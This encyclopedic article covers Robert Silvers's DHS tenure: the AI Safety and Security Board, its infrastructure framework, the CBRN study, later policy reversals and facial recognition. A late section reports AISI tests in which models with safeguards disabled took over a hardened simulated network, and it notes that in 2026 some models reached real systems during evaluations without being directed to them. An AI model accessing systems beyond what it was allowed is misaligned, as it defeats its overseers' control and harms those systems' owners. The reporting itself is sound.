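Critics focused on the technology companies. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement" (quoted in Goldman (2024), *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*). Others objected that the board had no major developer of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), such as Meta, Hugging Face or Elon Musk's xAI. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* described the fear that companies selling closed models would recommend against open ones "for 'safety reasons'" when they had a commercial motive. The venture capital firm a16z made a similar argument in a newspaper opinion piece, though it had its own stake as an investor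 in open-source AI companies.

Mayorkas replied that the executives understood the board's mission, which was "not a mission that is about business development". Asked why the board had no social media companies, he told reporters that their work was not central to its concerns (FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*). That was a reasonable answer about Facebook, but it did not address Meta's role as the developer of Llama, a widely used family of open models that infrastructure companies could build on.

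Silvers had told the February conference that the new board was "modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board". Neither board could order a company to do anything. The review board investigated past incidents, while the AI board gave general advice about future risks.

The two boards also handled conflicts of interest differently. The review board tried to keep its members' employers out of its work, while Mayorkas wanted the AI board's executives to put its advice into practice at their own companies. This made the advice more likely to be adopted, but it also meant that companies helped write the standards by which others might judge them.

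### The November 2024 framework

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS released on 14 November 2024. The April guidelines had mainly addressed the companies that run infrastructure, while the framework also covered their suppliers, civil society and government. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the framework's five areas of duty as securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects.

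Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and the law firm Alston & Bird describe what DHS asked of each group:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Check hardware and software suppliers, control access, protect data centres, scan for weaknesses, plan backups for critical services and give customers a way to report suspicious activity |
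| AI developers | Test models for dangerous capabilities, bias and likely failures; protect privacy; support independent assessments of higher-risk models; help customers assess the risks themselves |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Involve people in consequential decisions, protect customer data, tell the public how they use AI, monitor its performance and share the results with developers |
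| Civil society, including universities and consumer groups | Research the effects of AI, help to develop standards and educate the public and policymakers |
| Governments | Advance safety standards through law and regulation, fund research and responsible AI programmes, avoid discriminatory uses and cooperate with other countries |

For example, an electric utility might buy an AI system that recommends how to reroute power when a storm damages its lines. The seller may build the system on another firm's model and run it in a third firm's cloud. Both the seller and the model's maker would count as AI developers under the framework, because that group includes firms that give infrastructure companies access to a model through an application.

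The cloud provider would secure the computers and arrange a backup in case a data centre failed during the storm. The model's maker would test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities and common failures. The maker could not easily know how the model would behave on a power grid, so the seller would need to test the finished system in ordinary conditions and rare emergencies, and give the utility enough information to judge the results. If the seller adapted the system using household meter readings, the utility would have to protect its customers' data.

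The utility would also decide how much to let the system do, and might require a control-room operator to approve any recommendation that would cut off a hospital. Suppose the model's maker then released an update and the system began to underestimate demand on very hot days. The utility should notice the errors through its own monitoring, stop relying on those recommendations and tell the seller, which would work with the model's maker on a fix. The cloud provider would check whether an intruder had caused the problem.

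The DHS framework set no penalty for a party that failed to do its part. An electric utility would have to rely on its contracts, and a small one may have little power to demand test results from a large AI company. Mandatory security standards for the grid would still apply, but they bind grid companies, not AI developers.

#### Arguments over voluntary rules

Mayorkas argued that industry's help had made the framework practical and that wide adoption could prevent premature regulation that would "suffocate our inventiveness" (Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*). Voluntary advice is also easier to revise as the technology changes, and it can become an industry standard without a new law, as Morrison Foerster thought this framework might. Mayorkas said that all 23 people then on the board supported it. Getting rival companies and civil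 rights groups to agree was an achievement, although voluntary advice is easier to agree on than binding rules.

Biden himself had written in April that voluntary measures were not enough for infrastructure security, and his AI order had planned for mandatory rules. Goldman cited a recent example of voluntary cooperation falling short in Britain, where AI companies had reportedly not given the government's AI Safety Institute the access to new models that it expected. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act classifies AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure as high-risk and legally requires its providers to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

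The framework was probably most useful to operators who already wanted to buy AI carefully and needed to know what to ask their suppliers. It gave much less protection against a company that preferred to save money by being less careful.

### AI and weapons threats

Biden had also asked DHS to evaluate how AI might help someone develop or produce CBRN weapons, particularly biological ones, and how it might help defend against them. The department's report to the president had to identify the types of models that might pose a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use.

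The order required DHS to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and outside organisations that test models. This gave the department access to people who knew what the models could do, though some worked for companies that any new rules would affect. DHS announced on 29 April 2024 that it had completed the study, in a release distributed by PublicNow (2024). It published the report that June.

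The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office concluded that AI could lower the barriers to an attack for everyone from beginners to trained scientists, and so increase the chance of a successful attack over time. It warned that gaps in existing rules for chemical and biological research, combined with wider use of AI, could make both deliberate misuse and accidents more likely. The office also found that AI could improve threat detection and the response to an attack. Its report mainly recommended closer cooperation between government, AI companies and scientists, and shared guidance on developing and releasing risky models.

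These conclusions were about what AI might do, based on the models of early 2024. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The 240-day period for work on mandatory guidelines had ended less than a month earlier, and no general mandate had followed. On 23 January, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development.

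A DHS memo of 20 January 2025 removed the AI board's members, and a termination notice of 12 March ended the board itself. Mayorkas had said the previous November that he hoped the board would persist and predicted that the framework "will endure" in any case (Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*). DHS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the framework or the April guidelines, and companies can still follow them. But the framework lost its main promoters when the board ended. Companies never had to report whether they followed either document, so it is hard to tell how many still do.

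National Security Memorandum 22 outlasted the AI order. In March 2025, Trump told officials to review the memorandum and recommend whether to revise, rescind or replace it.

The new administration continued some of the earlier approach. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DHS set up a centre where infrastructure companies could share information about AI-related threats, and that it advise them on weaknesses in AI systems. The plan gave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a leading role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, including biological risks, on which Biden had asked DHS to report. In December 2025 CISA and several foreign partners published advice on using AI in the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. Like the 2024 guidelines, it covered human oversight and testing.

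On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave DHS 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of civilian federal computer systems, while other officials did the same for military and national security systems. According to Seldon's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Advance AI Innovation and Security*, the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing or advance approval of AI models.

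For infrastructure companies, the most important change may be a new clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury is to set up with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, AI companies and infrastructure operators can volunteer to work with the clearinghouse, which will coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute security updates. The clearinghouse is more hands-on than the 2024 guidance and could help a utility that lacks the staff to find flaws itself. It would do little about AI systems that make bad decisions without being attacked. heise online also pointed out that the order does not require the clearinghouse to disclose the flaws publicly, which would let the NSA and its partners decide what to do with the flaws they find.

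## Silvers's public views on AI and DHS's own use of it

Silvers wanted the government to adopt AI quickly and write safety rules for it at the same time. He made his fullest public statements on the subject at a conference in early October 2023 and in interviews on 12 February and 1 August 2024.

At the October conference he said that DHS should be "early and aggressive adopters of the technology" and lead in writing rules for its own programmes, according to GovCIO's *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter* (2023). He hoped AI would help officers find fentanyl, which is hard to detect because shipments are so small, and make airport screening faster and more accurate. He said officials had to be humble about how well they understood AI. The government was competing with companies for the same experts, he said, and could succeed only by working "shoulder to shoulder" with the developers.

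At the State of the Net conference in February, Silvers complained about the "doom and gloom" at many AI events. He predicted that AI would cure cancer and open up opportunities for people who grew up without advantages. He gave no argument for the first prediction. For the second, he gave the modest example that someone whose family and school never taught them to write a résumé could now get help from a chatbot.

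He did take some dangers seriously, and mentioned fraudulent emails that language models had made more convincing, deepfakes from hostile governments and the possible use of AI to develop biological weapons. He repeated that he wanted AI in hospitals, power grids and financial markets to fail safely. These dangers all involved people misusing AI or systems breaking down. He did not raise the possibility that an advanced system might act against its operators' wishes, which worries many of the researchers who warn of disaster.

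Silvers thought American companies were ahead of China's in AI, but not by enough to justify complacency, and he wanted policy to support a strong domestic industry. In August he told the Washington AI Network that the United States was still ahead, but that staying ahead was "not a foregone conclusion." He did not say how he measured the lead.

Silvers was more cautious about international rules. In February, a former British MP reminded him that the United States had proposed the League of Nations and then stayed out, and asked whether it would join a world AI body. Silvers did not say whether it would, and called it an open question what global governance, "if any", would look like. For the time being, he preferred talks with allies and voluntary commitments from the leading companies.

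### AI for attack and defence

In the same interview Silvers said it was not yet clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and he expected both to have successes. At the time he saw far more promising defensive uses than actual harmful ones, "but that's a snapshot". Security companies had long used AI to pick out unusual activity on busy networks, while criminals and hostile states were mostly experimenting with it.

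He offered no figures, and the comparison is hard to make from public information because companies advertise their defensive tools while attackers hide theirs.

Silvers also argued that organisations could protect themselves if they invested enough. He pointed to Ukraine, which moved government data to the cloud and brought in Western security companies before the 2022 invasion. It then repelled more Russian cyberattacks than expected.

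Tests published on 1 December 2026 make that confidence harder to hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026) described the task in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. With no human help and no instructions beyond the goal, it had to take control of the Windows computers in the research division by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

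*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the title is much shorter than the median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that no model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026.

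Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.
- Automated security software protected the computers, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
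- A misconfigured router let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so it differed from most companies' networks in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Zorz noted that the models might have done even better with larger budgets or a human guiding them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that September, had been more reassuring. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

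These tests measured what the models could do, whereas Silvers had been talking about what people were doing with them. His remarks are better compared with reports of real attacks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its account of those attacks during the autumn of 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expected attacks to grow because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

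By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. A week later the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

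AI has also helped defenders a great deal. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In April 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology and security companies, which National Law Review's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* (2026) urged hospitals and banks to follow closely. However, a fix protects only the organisations that install it, so an attacker can still succeed by finding one that has not.

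Silvers's forecast of wins for both attackers and defenders has therefore held up, but the British evidence shows that criminals have moved well beyond the experiments he described. That evidence does not show that harmful uses now outnumber defensive ones.

Silvers had compared AI to a knife or fire, which people can use for good or bad. Some incidents in 2026 do not fit that comparison. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, although nobody had directed them at those systems. They mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

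### DHS's rules for its own AI

Silvers spoke publicly for DHS's use of AI, but other officials ran it. In April 2023 Mayorkas created an AI Task Force, led by the chief information officer, Eric Hysen, and the under secretary for science and technology, Dimitri Kusnezov. DHS (2023) credited the task force with writing the two main policies the department announced that September. Mayorkas also made Hysen the department's first chief AI officer that month.

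| Measure | Date | Responsible officials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on acquiring and using AI | August 2023 | Mayorkas issued it; Hysen and Kusnezov's task force wrote it |
| Facial recognition directive | September 2023 | Hysen and Kusnezov's task force |
| AI roadmap | March 2024 | Mayorkas and Hysen |
| Generative AI playbook | January 2025, after Silvers left | Mayorkas and Hysen |
| Directive replacing the 2023 AI policy | January 2025, after Silvers left | Randolph Alles, under secretary for management |

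Silvers's office probably commented on some of these drafts, but no public account credits it with writing any of them.

The August 2023 policy required DHS's components to follow a federal order on trustworthy AI from Trump's first term. It barred them from using AI to make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and other personal characteristics. Border and immigration officers often have lawful reasons to consider nationality, and the policy left DHS to decide what counted as inappropriate. A working group was to advise components on risks to privacy and civil rights. HSToday reported that a permanent directive was due within 12 months, but it took about 17.

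The 2024 roadmap announced three trials of generative AI, which produces text or other material in response to a request:

- **Criminal investigations.** Homeland Security Investigations tried using a language model to search and summarise reports, so that investigators could find connections between cases.
- **Disaster planning.** The Federal Emergency Management Agency tried using AI to help local governments draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters.
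- **Officer training.** US Citizenship and Immigration Services built a tool that let officers practise interviewing refugees and asylum seekers.

Mayorkas said the results would shape DHS's future use of AI, according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Roadmap Outlines Trustworthy Development Plan*. DHS finished the first phase that autumn and used the lessons in its January 2025 playbook, which advised other public agencies on matters such as choosing projects, training staff and testing tools with users. DHS does not seem to have published figures on how much time the tools saved or how often they made mistakes, so outsiders cannot judge how well they worked.

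Silvers's favourite example of DHS's use of AI was at the border. In August 2024 he said that the department was using machine-learning models to check vehicles' travel histories and other factors for anything suspicious, and that the models had recently led officers to a vehicle carrying 75 kilos of narcotics. One seizure shows that such a model can work, but judging how well it works would also require knowing how many innocent drivers it flagged.

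In February, an audience member said he could not find the fentanyl work in DHS's public list of AI uses. Silvers agreed that the department should explain itself better. He said that if the public stopped trusting AI, "a lot else will collapse with it". By December 2024, the list covered 158 active uses.

The directive that Alles signed in January 2025 went further than the policy it replaced. It barred staff from relying on an AI output as the sole basis for an enforcement action or for denying government benefits, and from using AI for unlawful or improper mass surveillance (FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*). Later that month, DHS's inspector general found that the department had appointed officials and issued guidance on AI, but needed to do more to ensure it used AI appropriately.

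The Trump administration kept investing in AI. GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025) described new projects across the department that August. DHS does not appear to have announced that it was withdrawing the January 2025 directive, but the status of the facial recognition rules is different.

### Facial recognition

DHS issued its facial recognition directive, number 026-11, in the same month that GAO criticised the department. MeriTalk reported that GAO had found that DHS and the Justice Department used the technology between 2019 and 2022 without requiring proper staff training.

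Under the directive, DHS had to test every facial recognition system for bias, review existing uses and keep checking their performance. The privacy office, the civil rights office and Hysen's office had to review new uses. American citizens could opt out of certain uses unrelated to law enforcement. Officers could not take any law or civil enforcement action based solely on a match.

At the February 2024 conference, Silvers was asked whether DHS would ever suspend facial recognition if it found widespread problems. He did not answer directly. He said travellers overwhelmingly liked it because it saved them time. He also said DHS deleted data automatically, kept it very briefly or not at all unless a specific investigation needed it, and allowed audits. Silvers conceded that in the wrong hands the technology could be "a tool for repression". He argued that a democracy should therefore use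 it in a limited way, with safeguards that someone independent could verify.

DHS tested several systems under the directive and published detailed results, including some unfavourable ones, in January 2025. The systems worked more than 99 per cent of the time on average for fully operational uses such as airport identity checks, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*. MeriTalk reported that results also differed between volunteers with lighter and darker skin. DHS's own science directorate ran the tests, so they fell short of the independent verification that Silvers had described.

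Lawmakers and privacy advocates remained alarmed about the spread of facial recognition at airports even though travellers could opt out, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The technology's popularity with travellers was a weak answer to this objection, because people who like a faster queue may not have considered what else the government could do with it.

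That question became more urgent after Silvers left. By late 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were scanning people's faces on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, reported that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep their data for 15 years, even if they were citizens. Agents could reportedly treat a match as proof of a person's immigration status despite evidence to the contrary. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) contrasted these practices with the 2023 directive and asked ICE to stop.

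Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that agents had also used the app on American protesters. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* called the app unproven and criticized ICE for deploying it while it was still a test version.

The airport results are weak evidence of the app's accuracy. An airport checkpoint usually compares a traveller's face with the photo on their own identity document, in good light. The app searches government databases for a stranger's face, which gives it many more chances to pick the wrong person. A mistake on the street could also lead to an arrest, whereas at the airport an officer would normally check the document by hand.

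It is unclear whether the directive still applies. DHS removed the text from its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later asked, DHS could not confirm that the directive was still official policy. The board's staff recommended that DHS restore it or issue something similar. Illinois and Chicago have since alleged in a lawsuit that DHS rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

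If Alles's AI directive remains in force, its ban on relying solely on AI for enforcement should still apply to facial matches. But the directive would not restore the opt-out or the specific testing rules. Silvers had defended facial recognition by describing DHS's limits on it, which the department could change without approval from Congress.

### Silvers's work since leaving DHS

Silvers co-chairs the national security practice at Ropes & Gray and is a distinguished fellow at NYU. According to his NYU profile, he advises clients on cyber security, AI security and governance, foreign investment reviews and forced-labour rules, and they value his "intuitive sense" of how agencies will react. He handled or influenced government policy in all of these areas at DHS.

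In August 2025 Ropes & Gray announced that Silvers had joined the board of the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and John Hope Bryant, an entrepreneur who runs the non-profit Operation HOPE, founded the council in 2023 and chair it together. It aims to address ethical problems in AI and spread the technology's benefits widely. Silvers had said something similar in February 2024 about people who grew up without advantages. Altman had sat on DHS's AI Safety and Security Board, and OpenAI built the models that broke into Zero Energy.

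Moving from government to a law firm is common in Washington, and nothing public suggests that Silvers broke any rule. But his clients may include companies that gain or lose from the policies he discusses, and law firms rarely name their clients. This possible interest is relevant to his comments on how strictly the government should regulate AI or investigate a breach.

Silvers appears to have published little under his own name about AI or China since leaving office. His firm, Ropes & Gray, writes about the subject regularly. Its *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now* (2026) told clients in July that the European Central Bank wanted major lenders to produce plans for AI-driven cyber risk by the end of October. This is the firm's advice and should not be taken as Silvers's own opinion. It is not publicly known whether he has changed his mind since 2024 about the balance between attackers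 and defenders.
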